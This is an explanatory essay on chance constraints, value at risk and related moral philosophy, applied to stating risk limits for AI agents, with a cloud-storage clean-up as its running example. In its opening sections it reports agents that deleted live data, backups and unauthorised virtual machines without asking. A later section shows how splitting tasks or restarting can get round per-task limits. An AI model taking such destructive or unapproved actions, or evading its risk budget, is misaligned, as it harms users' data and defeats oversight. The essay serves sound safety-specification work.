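# Chance constraints and risk measures for telling AI agents how much risk is acceptable

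## From "act safely" to a stated limit

Chance constraints and risk measures are mathematical ways to state how much risk a decision-maker may take. A chance constraint limits the probability of a specified bad event. A risk measure turns the whole spread of possible losses into one number, which a person can then limit. Both come from operations research and finance. AI agents are programs that carry out a task by taking actions such as running commands or deleting files. These tools are relevant to agents because agents now often work with nobody watching each step. The people in charge of them mostly state limits on risk in phrases such as "act safely" or "with negligible risk". These phrases don't specify which events to avoid, how often they may happen, or how bad they may be when they do.

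### Clearing out the old storage

Suppose a company tells an agent to clear out its old cloud storage "safely". The storage holds 1,000 folders, and deleting one saves $20 in fees over the coming year. Some folders may be live, meaning that a person or a program still depends on them, and rebuilding a live folder after a deletion costs $1,000. The agent has to infer which folders are live from clues. The owners have labeled 400 folders as deletable, and these are certainly not live. Nobody has opened another 500 for three years, and each of these has a 1-in-100,000 chance of being live. Nobody has opened the last 100 for six months, and each of these has a 1-in-100 chance of being live.

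The figures are illustrative, but agents have caused this kind of accident on real systems. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that the developer Alexey Grigorev asked Anthropic's coding agent to clear up duplicate cloud resources. The agent worked from a file that also described a second, live website, and it destroyed both sites, a database of 2.5 years of records, and the snapshots Grigorev had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day. Another developer asked the same agent to rebuild a test copy of a project, which meant deleting about 7,300 files. According to Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026), it also deleted 48,218 live files within 103 seconds, because 614 folders in the copy were links to the originals.

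AI developers see such cases internally. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user who authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (computers that exist only as software). The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could not find those names, ran its clean-up on three other machines without asking, and later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of them may have been lost. The request need not sound dangerous. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, sorted the small changes of wording that turned harmless requests into harmful behaviour. It placed 100 of those changes, or 22.9%, in a group where asking for a "clean" or "tidy" result led to destructive deletion.

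OpenAI describes the absolute rate of such misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol as low. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, reports roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as for Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Nobody can judge whether either level is low enough until someone states the limit.

### Three readings of "safely"

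If the company means that the agent must never delete live data, the agent deletes only the 400 labelled folders. If the owners had labelled none, it would delete nothing, because access logs can't bring the probability that a folder is live down to exactly zero.

Or the company may mean that the agent should delete live data only very rarely. The company then has to set a numerical limit, for example that at most one clean-up in 100 may destroy any live folder. The 500 folders that nobody has opened for three years carry a combined risk of about 0.5%, so the agent can delete them as well. Adding even one of the six-month folders would raise the total to about 1.5%, so the agent leaves all 100 of them alone.

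A third possibility is that the agent should delete a folder whenever the saving is worth the risk. Deleting a six-month folder saves 20 dollars and carries a 1-in-100 chance of losing 1,000 dollars, which is an average loss of 10 dollars, so under this rule the agent deletes everything.

| Reading of "safely" | Folders deleted | Saving (dollars) | Chance of deleting at least one live folder | Average loss (dollars) |
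|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never delete live data | 400 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete it only very rarely (at most 1% of clean-ups) | 900 | 18,000 | about 0.5% | 5 |
| Delete it if the saving is worth the risk | 1,000 | 20,000 | about 64% | 1,005 |

The 64% figure is correct if the folders' chances of being live are independent of each other. An owner who had "very rarely" in mind would find that risk far too high. But an agent that weighs cost against benefit is sometimes the more cautious one. If losing a live folder cost 10 million dollars, even a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing one would cost 100 dollars on average, five times the saving. That agent would then delete only the 400 labelled folders, while an agent under the 1% ceiling would still delete 900, because the ceiling limits only the chance of an accident, whatever its size.

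### The basic concepts

An outcome is the complete result of a clean-up, for instance "all 1,000 folders gone, two of them live". A loss is a number for how bad an outcome is, where larger is always worse. The outcome in this example has a loss of 2,000 dollars. Before the agent starts, nobody knows which outcome will follow, and the most anyone can write down is a probability distribution, which lists the possible losses and the probability of each. If the agent deletes every folder, the loss is zero with probability 36%, 1,000 dollars with probability 37%, 2,000 dollars with probability 19%, and more than that with probability 8%.

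Risk analyses often summarize a distribution with a single number, such as the expected value or a quantile. The expected value is the average of the possible losses, each weighted by its probability. Here it is 1,005 dollars, although no single clean-up loses exactly that amount. The 95% quantile is the smallest loss that at least 95% of cases do not exceed. Here it is 3,000 dollars, since about 8% of clean-ups lose more than 2,000 dollars and only about 2% lose more than 3,000. For the agent that deletes 900 folders, the 95% and 99% quantiles are both zero, although that agent can still destroy live data.

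A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions based on what it has seen, such as "delete a folder if nobody has opened it for three years". A trajectory is one run of the agent, from first action to last. Chance affects each run, so the same policy produces different trajectories. A risk limit therefore applies to the policy, and a single run without an accident is weak evidence that the policy meets it. For example, the policy of deleting everything has a 64% chance of an accident, but more than one in three clean-ups under it would still be accident-free.

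An objective is a quantity that the agent should make as large as it can, and a constraint is a condition that its policy has to meet even if that lowers the objective. When the agent weighs savings against losses, both are part of the objective, so a large enough saving outweighs any risk. Under the 1% ceiling, the saving is the objective and the ceiling is a constraint, so no saving can justify a 2% risk. The agent also gains nothing by reducing the risk further once it meets the ceiling.

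The standard model for making a sequence of decisions with uncertain outcomes is the Markov decision process, which dates from the operations research of the 1950s. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state after the agent acts in the present one. In the storage example, the state includes which folders remain and which of them are live, the actions include deleting a folder, keeping it and asking its owner, and the reward is the fee saved. "Markov" means that the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. Because the agent cannot see whether a folder is live, the clean-up needs an extension called a *partially observable* Markov decision process. In this model, the agent receives only clues about the state, such as access logs, and its policy chooses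 actions based on the clues gathered so far.

### The general form and where it came from

With these concepts, most ways of making "safely" precise fit one template:

> maximise the expected total reward over all policies,
> subject to: risk of the policy ≤ limit.

For the storage agent under the 1% ceiling, the problem is to maximise the expected saving subject to P(the agent deletes at least one live folder) ≤ 0.01. Setting the limit to zero turns the instruction into "never delete a live folder". Dropping the constraint and subtracting the loss from the reward turns it into "delete one only if it is worth it". Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the same template for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. They treat writing down the constraint as one step and finding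 a good policy as the next, and observe that researchers had put most of their effort into the second.

The template is much older than AI agents. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, introduced it to operations research for planning under uncertainty, with an industrial example. Their *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963) described a method that permits violations up to specified probability limits. In finance, Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath (1999) set out the properties a sound risk measure should have. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) worked on optimising conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst cases. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes this measure as widely used in finance and engineering. Reinforcement learning and robot planning took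 up the subject in several ways. Heger presented a worst-case criterion in 1994, and Altman covered constrained Markov decision processes in 1999. In 2015, Ono and colleagues applied chance constraints to robotic space exploration, and *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* applied conditional value at risk to step-by-step decisions. Achiam and colleagues introduced a widely used training algorithm in 2017. Most recently, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers under such limits for a humanoid robot and a small drone.

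### Four choices that the form leaves open

Someone has to define the violation, the event that must not happen. In the storage example, it could be the loss of a live folder or any deletion without the user's approval. OpenAI's scale for grading misbehaviour lists deleting data from cloud storage without requesting the user's approval among its severe examples. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that generates test scenarios for agents, includes one in which a user asks for old files that look unused and wants "a practical cleanup plan today". The agent may list candidates and estimate the space they take up, but it fails the test if it deletes them without explicit confirmation for the exact files. Either violation can happen without the other, since an agent can delete unneeded files without asking, or delete a live file because its owner approved the deletion by mistake.

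Limits differ in form as well as severity. Wachi and colleagues review seven common forms, and two that sound alike can produce quite different conduct. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example in which moving left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and moving right stops both. If total damage must stay within 5 in every run, the best policy moves left five times and then right, so every run ends with exactly 5 units of damage. If only the *average* damage must stay within 5, a policy that moves left with probability 5/6 at each step earns the same average reward. About one run in six then ends with no damage, and about one in six ends with 10 units or more. Mestres and colleagues show that, for robots, limiting the probability of a collision during a run is not equivalent to limiting the expected total of some safety cost, although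 the second limit can guarantee the first if the cost is suitably chosen.

Someone also has to choose the number. In the storage example, a ceiling of 1% lets the agent delete 900 folders and save 18,000 dollars. A ceiling of 0.1% lets it delete only 500 folders, including 100 of the 500 that nobody has opened for three years, and the saving drops to 10,000 dollars. Whoever picks the number is deciding whether the extra safety is worth 8,000 dollars, and the word "negligible" doesn't help them decide.

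Last, whether a policy satisfies the limit can depend on where the probability comes from. The 1-in-100,000 figure could be the agent's own guess, an engineer's estimate or a frequency from past clean-ups. Mestres and colleagues state their limit in terms of the true probabilities, which the learning system has to estimate from sample runs, so their guarantee includes a margin for bias in the estimates and for the finite number of runs. An agent working in someone's files may have no sample runs. In the deletion that Infobae reported, the linked folders looked like ordinary ones, so an estimate based on the folder listing would have put the chance of touching live files near zero, and a 1% limit would have allowed the deletion.

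## Deciding what counts as a violation and over what span

A limit such as "at most 1%" is incomplete until someone specifies which event counts as a violation and whether the limit covers one action, one task, one year, one agent or all copies of the agent together. In the storage example, the violation was deleting at least one live folder, and the span was one clean-up. The company could reasonably have picked a different event or span, and the same 1% would then have let the agent delete a very different number of folders.

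### The event

Defining a violation by the outcome of the whole trajectory covers harms that a list of forbidden actions, such as deleting a live folder, may miss. Some harms contain no action that is obviously bad in itself. *DreamGuard* (2026), a system that screens an agent's actions before they run, distinguishes actions that are immediately hazardous from actions that look harmless but contribute to a hazardous outcome later. For example, an agent might move the only backup of a database to a temporary disk to free up space, then empty that disk an hour later because temporary disks are normally safe to empty. A user can also cause this kind of harm deliberately. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) deals with harmful goals that a user splits into plausible requests, so that the intent shows only over the whole trajectory.

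If the company defines a violation by its outcome, such as losing more than 5,000 dollars' worth of data in a clean-up, the agent can destroy five live folders worth 1,000 dollars each without committing one. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) studies limits on the chance that a run's total cost passes a threshold. It notes that small errors in the model can determine whether a policy meets such a limit, because they shift probability across the threshold. Outcomes can also take a long time to discover. If the accountants open a folder only once a year, in January, they won't notice a February deletion until the following January, long after the clean-up has been recorded as a success.

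If a violation means deleting at least one live folder, losing one folder counts the same as losing 50, so an agent that has already deleted one has no reason under the limit to spare the others. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) found that controllers under such limits can even commit violations on purpose in some runs because those runs score well on the controller's objective.

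### How small risks add up

Suppose each action has a probability p of causing a violation, independently of the others. The chance that n actions all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one violation is

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a risk of 0.1% per action and 1,000 actions, this comes to 63%.

| Risk per action | 100 actions | 1,000 actions | 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
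| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

If the total chance of a violation over 1,000 actions is capped at 1%, an even split allows each action 0.001%. No fixed allowance works for an endless run, because if each action has a chance p of a violation, the chance of completing n actions without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. A violation eventually becomes almost certain. The allowance would have to shrink fast enough for the total to stay finite. For instance, it could start at 0.5% for the first action and halve with each one after that. These allowances add up to 1%, but the tenth action already gets only about 0.001%, and the agent soon can't do anything with a measurable risk. In practice, someone therefore has to specify when the span ends.

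Real agents do not fail independently from one step to the next. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* ran the same 180 test scenarios with a maximum of four exchanges between a simulated attacker and the agent, then with a maximum of ten, and the share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. If each exchange had carried the same independent risk and every run had used all its exchanges, the share at ten would have been about 76%. Part of the gap exists because some runs ended early. Part of it is probably also because some scenarios cause a failure almost at once and others hardly ever do, so extra exchanges add few failures. The rise was steeper for failures that build up from errors over many steps, from 62.9% to 80%. An "unsafe rate of 43%" from a four-exchange test is therefore a poor guide to how the agent will behave in a longer conversation.

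### The union bound, and separate and joint limits

One inequality avoids the assumption of independence. The union bound, or Boole's inequality, states that the chance of any violation is at most the sum of the separate chances:

> P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ).

However the events depend on each other, the sum is never lower than the chance that something goes wrong, because it counts every case in which something does, some of them more than once. Suppose 100 folders have not been opened for six months, and each has a 1% chance of being live. If the folders are independent, deleting them all has a 63% chance of destroying live data. If they all belong to one project and are either all live or all dead, the chance is 1%. If exactly one of them is live and nobody knows which, the chance is 100%. The sum is 100% in all three cases. For small risks, the sum is also close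 to the figure under independence. For the 500 folders that nobody has opened in three years, the sum is 0.5% and the independent figure is 0.499%. The bound applies only to the chance of at least one failure, not to the number of live folders lost at once.

A *separate* chance constraint limits the probability of a violation at each step: P(violation at step h) ≤ δ for every h. A *joint* chance constraint limits the probability of at least one violation during the run: P(violation at step 1 or 2 or … or n) ≤ δ. A policy that meets the joint limit also meets the separate limits at the same δ, but a policy that meets the separate limits can far exceed the joint one. With a separate limit of 0.1% on each of 1,000 steps, the probability of at least one violation during the run could be as high as 100%.

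People usually care about the joint version, which is much harder to compute with. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls solving it directly "extremely challenging" and uses Boole's inequality to replace it with a stricter limit on a sum. In the form Wachi and colleagues give for whole runs, the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. If an agent that enters an unsafe state typically stays there for 50 steps, the expected count is about 50 times the chance of entering, so the stricter limit rules out policies that the joint limit would accept. Planning algorithms that divide a joint limit among steps rely on the same inequality.

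### Getting round a limit per task

The storage agent may take a risk of at most 1% per clean-up. In a single clean-up it can therefore delete 900 folders, but none of the last 100. Suppose someone instead gives it 101 tasks. The first covers the 900 folders and carries a risk of 0.5%. Each of the others covers one six-month folder and carries a risk of 1%. Every task is within the limit, so the agent deletes all 1,000 folders, and the chance of destroying live data is 64%, the same as for the agent that ignored the limit.

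This can happen unintentionally. If a scheduler starts a clean-up every night, each with a 1% risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident within a year is 97%. The same effect can occur when an agent restarts after a crash and begins its count at zero, or when it hands parts of the job to helper agents with their own limits. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) adds up an agent's safety cost over one workflow and compares it with the remaining budget. This keeps the count from resetting between steps, but if every workflow starts with a full budget, a user can get a new one by starting another workflow.

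Whether a limit forbids an action can also depend on how people describe the harm. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, imagines two commanders who each want to test a missile, under a rule that ignores any possibility with a probability below 0.3%. The first missile has a 0.4% chance of hitting a building with 100 civilians inside, so the rule forbids the test. The second has a 0.2% chance of hitting a building with 99 civilians and a 0.2% chance of hitting one with 101. Both possibilities fall below the cut-off, so the rule permits a test that is just as dangerous. A company that set separate limits for losing payroll data, customer data and so on would have the same problem, which it could avoid by setting a joint limit on losing any of them.

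The remedy for splitting is a span that nobody can restart. US design rules for large aeroplanes, amended by an FAA (2024) final rule, use such spans to define how rare a failure must be. Under *14 C.F.R. § 25.4*, a "remote" failure condition is one that nobody expects in the entire life of a given aeroplane, though it may occur several times in the lives of a number of them. An "extremely remote" one may occur a few times in the total life of all aeroplanes of the type, and nobody expects an "extremely improbable" one even once in that total life. For calculations, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) uses an average probability per flight hour. An airline can't lower its total risk by flying the same hours in shorter hops, though it can still raise it by flying more.

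### Permitting each act and forbidding the pair

A longer or wider span also has a drawback, which moral philosophers identified while debating absolute prohibitions. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, considered someone who believes that killing certain innocent people is always wrong but is unsure whether a particular person is innocent. A natural rule is that the act is permissible only if the probability of a wrongful killing is below some threshold t.

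Their counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes, has two skiers on different paths down a mountain. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless a marksman shoots the skier first. The marksman may kill a deliberate attacker but must never kill someone who is causing the danger unwittingly. Each skier has a probability p of being unwitting, independently of the other, so the risk of killing at least one unwitting skier by shooting both is 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p². If t is 5% and p is 4%, the rule permits each shot on its own but forbids shooting both, because the combined risk is 7.84%.

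If the marksman judges each shot by itself, the verdict can depend on how many bullets he uses. Killing both skiers with one bullet is a single act with a risk of 7.84%, so the rule forbids it, yet the rule allows him to kill the same two skiers with two bullets. A limit per action creates the same problem for an agent that can delete 100 folders with either one command or 100 commands.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended the argument to every view on which one consideration outweighs any amount of another. A hard risk limit has this structure, since no saving can justify exceeding it. Huemer sees three options:

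- **Zero tolerance** forbids any act with a nonzero chance of a violation. Almost every act has one (any errand might break a promise one has forgotten), so the rule forbids nearly everything.
- **Maximal tolerance** applies the prohibition only when the violation is certain. Almost nothing is certain, so the prohibition never comes into play.
- **A threshold** leads to the skiers. It breaks a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if A is appropriate whether or not one does B, and B is appropriate whether or not one does A, then doing both is appropriate.

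The words "whether or not" exclude cases such as a bomb that is defused by cutting either of two wires but explodes if someone cuts both.

Setting a limit for a whole year of an agent's work in effect applies the threshold to sequences of acts as well as single ones. Huemer considers this approach and rejects it. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of the defendant's innocence was below a thousandth of the threshold, the chance of convicting at least one innocent person over millions of trials would still far exceed the threshold, so the courts would have to close. It is also unclear whose acts to count. If all juries' convictions count, the standard of proof has to rise with every trial held anywhere. If only a jury's own convictions count, one jury may convict at 95% certainty, while another needs 99% because it earlier convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent.

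Copies of an agent raise the same difficulty. If they share one allowance, a copy may have to refuse a fairly safe deletion because another copy has used the allowance up. If each has its own, the company can take more total risk by starting more copies. Huemer's solution is to drop the absolute priority and weigh each possible violation by its probability. The storage agent would then delete whatever is worth the risk and accept the 64%.

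This argument is a bigger problem for a moral theory than for a specification. An absolutist has to explain why the line between right and wrong should depend on what happened in another courtroom. A company that allows its agents a total risk of 1% a year is setting a budget, and people accept that what remains of a yearly budget in December depends on how much was used in March. But the courtroom example does show that a limit on the chance of *ever* doing harm becomes impossible to meet once an operation is large enough, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise calls such limits unworkable for governments. The aviation rules can cover a whole fleet only because they limit each failure condition separately, so they don't limit the total chance of an accident from any cause.

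### Three replies

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 that the constraint should apply separately to each person who might be wronged. Each skier then faces a 4% risk, which is below the 5% limit, so the marksman may shoot both. For a storage company with many customers, this would mean a risk limit for each customer, which is appealing because the company could promise it to each of them.

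A limit on the risk to each person fails when several risks fall on the same person, and Huemer gives a worse case. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and bombing it, which would kill the million innocent people there. No inhabitant faces a risk above 10%, so the limit forbids the shooting and allows the bombing. Similarly, an agent under a limit of 1% per customer could choose one of 200 customers at random and wipe that customer's data. Each customer's risk is 0.5%, which is within the limit, even though a violation is certain. A limit per person therefore needs to be combined with a limit on the total risk.

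In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney uses stochastic dominance to address the objection that any threshold is arbitrary. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. Suppose a man has a ticket to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Breaking a promise is the worst outcome and keeping one is the best. If he made no promise, both options fall between those extremes, and the game is better than painting. Painting dominates if the chance that he promised is 50% or more. At 49% it does not, because the game has a 51% chance of being at least as good as going to the game without having promised, and painting has only a 49% chance of being that good.

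So a threshold of 50% follows from a principle that is very hard to reject, but it is of little use for a storage agent, because it would allow a 49% risk of destroying live data. The threshold is also the same for white lies and for killing. Tarsney concedes that this is a difficulty and treats the result as a minimum that stricter rules may add to.

For the case of the skiers, Tarsney proposes "Minimalism", on which permissibility belongs to single choices and a combination of choices inherits it from its parts. The bullet that hits both skiers carries out two choices, and both are permissible. If the marksman can only shoot both or neither, however, there is one choice, and it is forbidden. Tarsney admits that this is counterintuitive but argues that absolutists must accept a result like this somewhere. If one person may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent to save ten others, then a thousand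 people may each do so, with a 99.996% chance that somebody innocent dies. It is then hard to say why one person may not run that risk a thousand times, or all at once with one button, and the series ends with killing ten people for certain to save 10,000. A lifetime "moral risk budget" for each person would stop the series, but Tarsney finds the idea implausible. For an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day, such a budget is just what its operator needs. Minimalism would only limit risk per decision, and the 101 storage tasks have already shown what such a limit lets through.

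Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* proves several results about which kinds of absolutism can survive. A theory fails if its prohibition depends only on an act's own possible outcomes and their probabilities, as a plain threshold does, because acceptable risks can accumulate into a sequence that matches a forbidden act, and the theory then gives the two different verdicts. Such a theory also gives no guidance when every option is over the threshold, because it forbids the less dangerous option along with the rest. An agent could easily face this problem, for instance halfway through moving a database, when going on and stopping both put data at risk. Maximising expected value with separate, additive values fixes this but gives up the constraint, because enough good can then outweigh any wrong.

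Two versions do survive. In the first, the agent ranks avoiding violations strictly above everything else and considers other benefits only to break ties, so the storage agent would delete the 400 labelled folders and nothing more. In the second, the total value of benefits levels off below a ceiling. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, saving any number of lives is worth less than 100 units and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000, so no number of lives saved can justify a risk above 10% of killing an innocent person. Splitting the job doesn't get round this limit, because the ceiling applies to all the benefits together. Restarting does get round it if the agent loses its record of the benefits it has already counted.

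The ceiling on benefits also has odd effects. Barrington describes the head of a charity whose arrival at work will save 5 million lives, which puts the value of saving lives so close to its ceiling that one more life counts for less than a dollar. Barrington's alternative is to rule out every act whose expected wrong is too great and then choose the best of the rest, still counting the remaining risk against each. Like the ceiling, this gives an agent a reason to keep reducing a risk that is already acceptable, which a bare cut-off on risk does not. Someone must still decide whether the "act" is one deletion, one clean-up or a year of them.

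### A violation clause for the storage agent

For the storage agent, a clause that deals with these problems could read:

> A violation occurs when the agent's actions make a folder that a person or program still depends on unusable, and nobody can fully restore it within 24 hours. Actions by any program or helper agent that the agent started count as its own. A loss counts if it is discovered within 12 months. The span is one calendar year and covers all tasks, sessions, restarts and copies of the agent that work for the company. The limit on the probability of at least one violation in that span is δ. After a first violation, all copies stop deleting until a named person lets them resume. When no risk allowance remains, the agent deletes only folders that their owners have labelled as deletable, and asks about the others. If every available action would exceed the limit, it takes the one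 with the lowest probability of a violation and alerts the operator.

If the company also objects to deletions without approval, that is a second event. It can have its own limit or come under the same joint limit.

The span matters as much as δ. Suppose four copies of the agent each do one clean-up a week, or 208 a year in total, each on a new set of folders like the one in the example. If the limit is 1% per clean-up, each clean-up deletes 900 folders, and the chance of destroying live data during the year is about 65%. If the limit is 1% for the whole year, split evenly, each clean-up is allowed a 0.0048% chance. The agent can then delete the 400 labelled folders but only four of the 500 that nobody has opened for three years, and the company gives up 9,920 dollars of savings per clean-up.

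## Choosing the form of the limit

The violation clause for the storage agent counts every lost folder alike, whether it held old holiday photos or the only copy of the payroll. Other forms of limit take the size of the loss into account, and choosing one form over another can change which plans an agent may carry out. Suppose the same company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new system. The agent finds three plans that cost the same and work equally well if nothing goes wrong:

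- Plan A has a 2% chance of losing $100,000, because staff may have to re-enter some recent orders by hand.
- Plan B has a 0.9% chance of losing $10 million, because the company may have to close its online shop for several weeks.
- Plan C has a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $400 million, because a mistake could make every customer's bank details public.

In all other cases the loss is zero. The figures are illustrative. Plan A fails most often but loses the least when it does, while plan C hardly ever fails but could ruin the company. The table checks each plan against five limits that a sensible manager might set.

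| Limit | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss: at most $10,000 | $2,000 | $90,000 | $4,000 | B |
| Chance of any loss: at most 1% | 2% | 0.9% | 0.001% | A |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of cases (CVaR): at most $500,000 | $100,000 | $9 million | $400,000 | B |
| Entropic risk at a scale of $1 million: at most $500,000 | $2,100 | $5.3 million | $388 million | B and C |
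| Average squared loss, in millions of dollars: at most 1 | 0.0002 | 0.9 | 1.6 | C |

Every plan fails at least one of these limits and passes at least two.

### Average loss

The simplest form limits the expected loss. With L for the loss and b for the allowance, it is

> E[L] ≤ b.

For plan B, the expected loss E[L] is 0.009 × $10 million = $90,000. The best argument for limiting expected loss is that the expected loss of 1,000 tasks is the sum of their individual expected losses, even if the tasks tend to fail together. A company can therefore divide a yearly allowance among its agents without accounting for how their losses are related. If the losses are small, numerous and mostly independent, the actual total for the year will also be close to the expected total.

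Losses don't average out this way in a single large migration. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, calls expectations "generally ridiculous" as safety constraints, because nobody would accept a structure that is safe only on average. He considers them suitable for long-run operations in which ups and downs can safely balance. A limit on average loss treats plan C the same as a certain loss of $4,000.

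A limit on expected loss can also let gains offset the risk of a large failure. If the company records savings as negative losses and plan B saves $100,000 for certain, the plan's expected loss is −$10,000. It then passes even a limit of zero, although its chance of a $10 million failure is still 0.9%.

### The probability of a violation, and value at risk

A chance constraint, P(V) ≤ δ, requires only a yes-or-no judgment of whether the violation V happened. This is useful for agents because many harms have no agreed price. A company can count publishing a customer's bank details as a violation without putting a dollar value on the customer's privacy.

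If the company does have a scale of loss, it can define the violation as a loss above some threshold c. The constraint is then P(L > c) ≤ δ, which turns out to be a limit on value at risk (VaR):

> VaR_α(L) = the smallest z for which P(L > z) ≤ α.

(Many finance texts label VaR by 1 − α, so their "99% VaR" is the VaR at α = 1% here.) At α = 1%, the VaR of plan A is $100,000, because a loss above zero has a probability of 2% and a loss above $100,000 has a probability of zero. The VaR of plans B and C is zero. The link between the two forms is

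> P(L > c) ≤ δ if and only if VaR_δ(L) ≤ c.

To see why, suppose that P(L > c) ≤ δ. Then c is one of the values of z that the definition allows, and VaR, the smallest of them, cannot be larger than c. Conversely, if VaR_δ(L) ≤ c, every loss above c is also above the VaR, and losses above the VaR have a total probability of at most δ. The 1% limit on the chance of any loss in the table therefore requires the VaR at 1% to be zero. A VaR limit doesn't need dollar values, only a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst and a cut-off.

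Simeone (2026) proves in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that an agent choosing the action with the best VaR acts as if it had picked a set of possible situations that contains the true one with probability 1 − α, and then prepared for the worst situation in that set. The agent does not need a full probability distribution, because conformal prediction can use past data to build sets that contain the true situation at the required rate on average. However, situations outside the set do not affect the choice. At α = 1%, the set for plan B can leave out the closure of the shop, and the agent then plans as though the closure were impossible.

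The main cost of chance constraints, as the storage example showed, is that they ignore severity. Rockafellar objects that the probability level alone does not distinguish between an inconvenience and a disaster. An agent can even meet such a limit by making its failures rarer and larger. One partial repair is to use several thresholds, for instance:

- any loss: a probability of at most 5%
- a loss above $1 million: at most 0.1%
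- a loss above $100 million: at most 1 in a million.

Plan A passes all three limits, plan B fails the one at $1 million and plan C fails the one at $100 million. Rockafellar describes this kind of staircase of limits but treats it as a temporary proposal, because each limit keeps the mathematical defects of VaR.

### What happens when risks combine

One of those defects appears if the company has two subsidiaries and the agent uses plan B for each. If the two moves fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.991², or about 1.8%. The VaR at 1% is zero for each move alone, but $10 million for the two together. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, point out that this happens whenever two events each have a probability of at most α but the chance that at least one occurs is above α.

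The agent could bring the VaR back to zero by putting both subsidiaries' records in one database, where a single failure would destroy both. The chance of a loss would fall to 0.9% again, but the loss would be $20 million. A VaR limit can therefore encourage an agent to keep everything in one place.

Artzner and colleagues proposed four properties in 1999 that rule out such results, and they called a risk measure with all four *coherent*. With ρ for the risk measure and L and M for two losses, the properties are:

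- Monotonicity: if L is never larger than M, then ρ(L) ≤ ρ(M). A plan that does at least as well in every case cannot fail a limit that the worse plan passes.
- Translation invariance: ρ(L + k) = ρ(L) + k for any fixed amount k. This puts risk in the same unit as the loss, so a reserve of $1,000 lowers the risk by $1,000.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(tL) = t·ρ(L) for any t above zero. The verdict stays the same when someone converts both the losses and the limit from dollars to euros.
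- Subadditivity: ρ(L + M) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(M). If a company gives each of ten agents an allowance of $50,000, their combined risk is at most $500,000, even if they tend to fail at the same time.

Some natural rules lack one of these properties. Many safety margins require the average loss plus some number of standard deviations to stay below a limit, where the standard deviation measures how widely the loss varies around its average. Rockafellar notes that this rule violates monotonicity. Suppose a plan can't lose anything and has a 1% chance of earning a $100 refund. Its average loss is −$1 and its standard deviation is about $9.95, so the average plus one standard deviation is about $8.95. Doing nothing scores zero, so the rule rates the plan as riskier than doing nothing.

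VaR has three of the four properties that make a risk measure coherent, lacking only subadditivity. Expected loss has all four, but Rockafellar calls it "feeble", so a risk measure can be coherent without being cautious.

Theorists disagree most about positive homogeneity. It implies that ten times the loss is exactly ten times the risk, but a company that can survive losing $10 million may not survive losing $100 million. Föllmer and Weber prefer a wider class called convex risk measures. These keep monotonicity and translation invariance, and they replace the other two properties with convexity:

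> ρ(tL + (1 − t)M) ≤ t·ρ(L) + (1 − t)·ρ(M) for every t between 0 and 1.

In words, spreading a job over two plans is never riskier than the weighted average of their risks.

### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases. In 100,000 runs of plan B, about 900 lose $10 million. The worst 1% consists of those 900 runs and 100 runs with no loss, so the average loss is $9 million. The worst 1,000 runs of plan C include one loss of $400 million, so they average $400,000. Plan A loses $100,000 in about 2,000 runs, so its worst 1,000 runs average $100,000.

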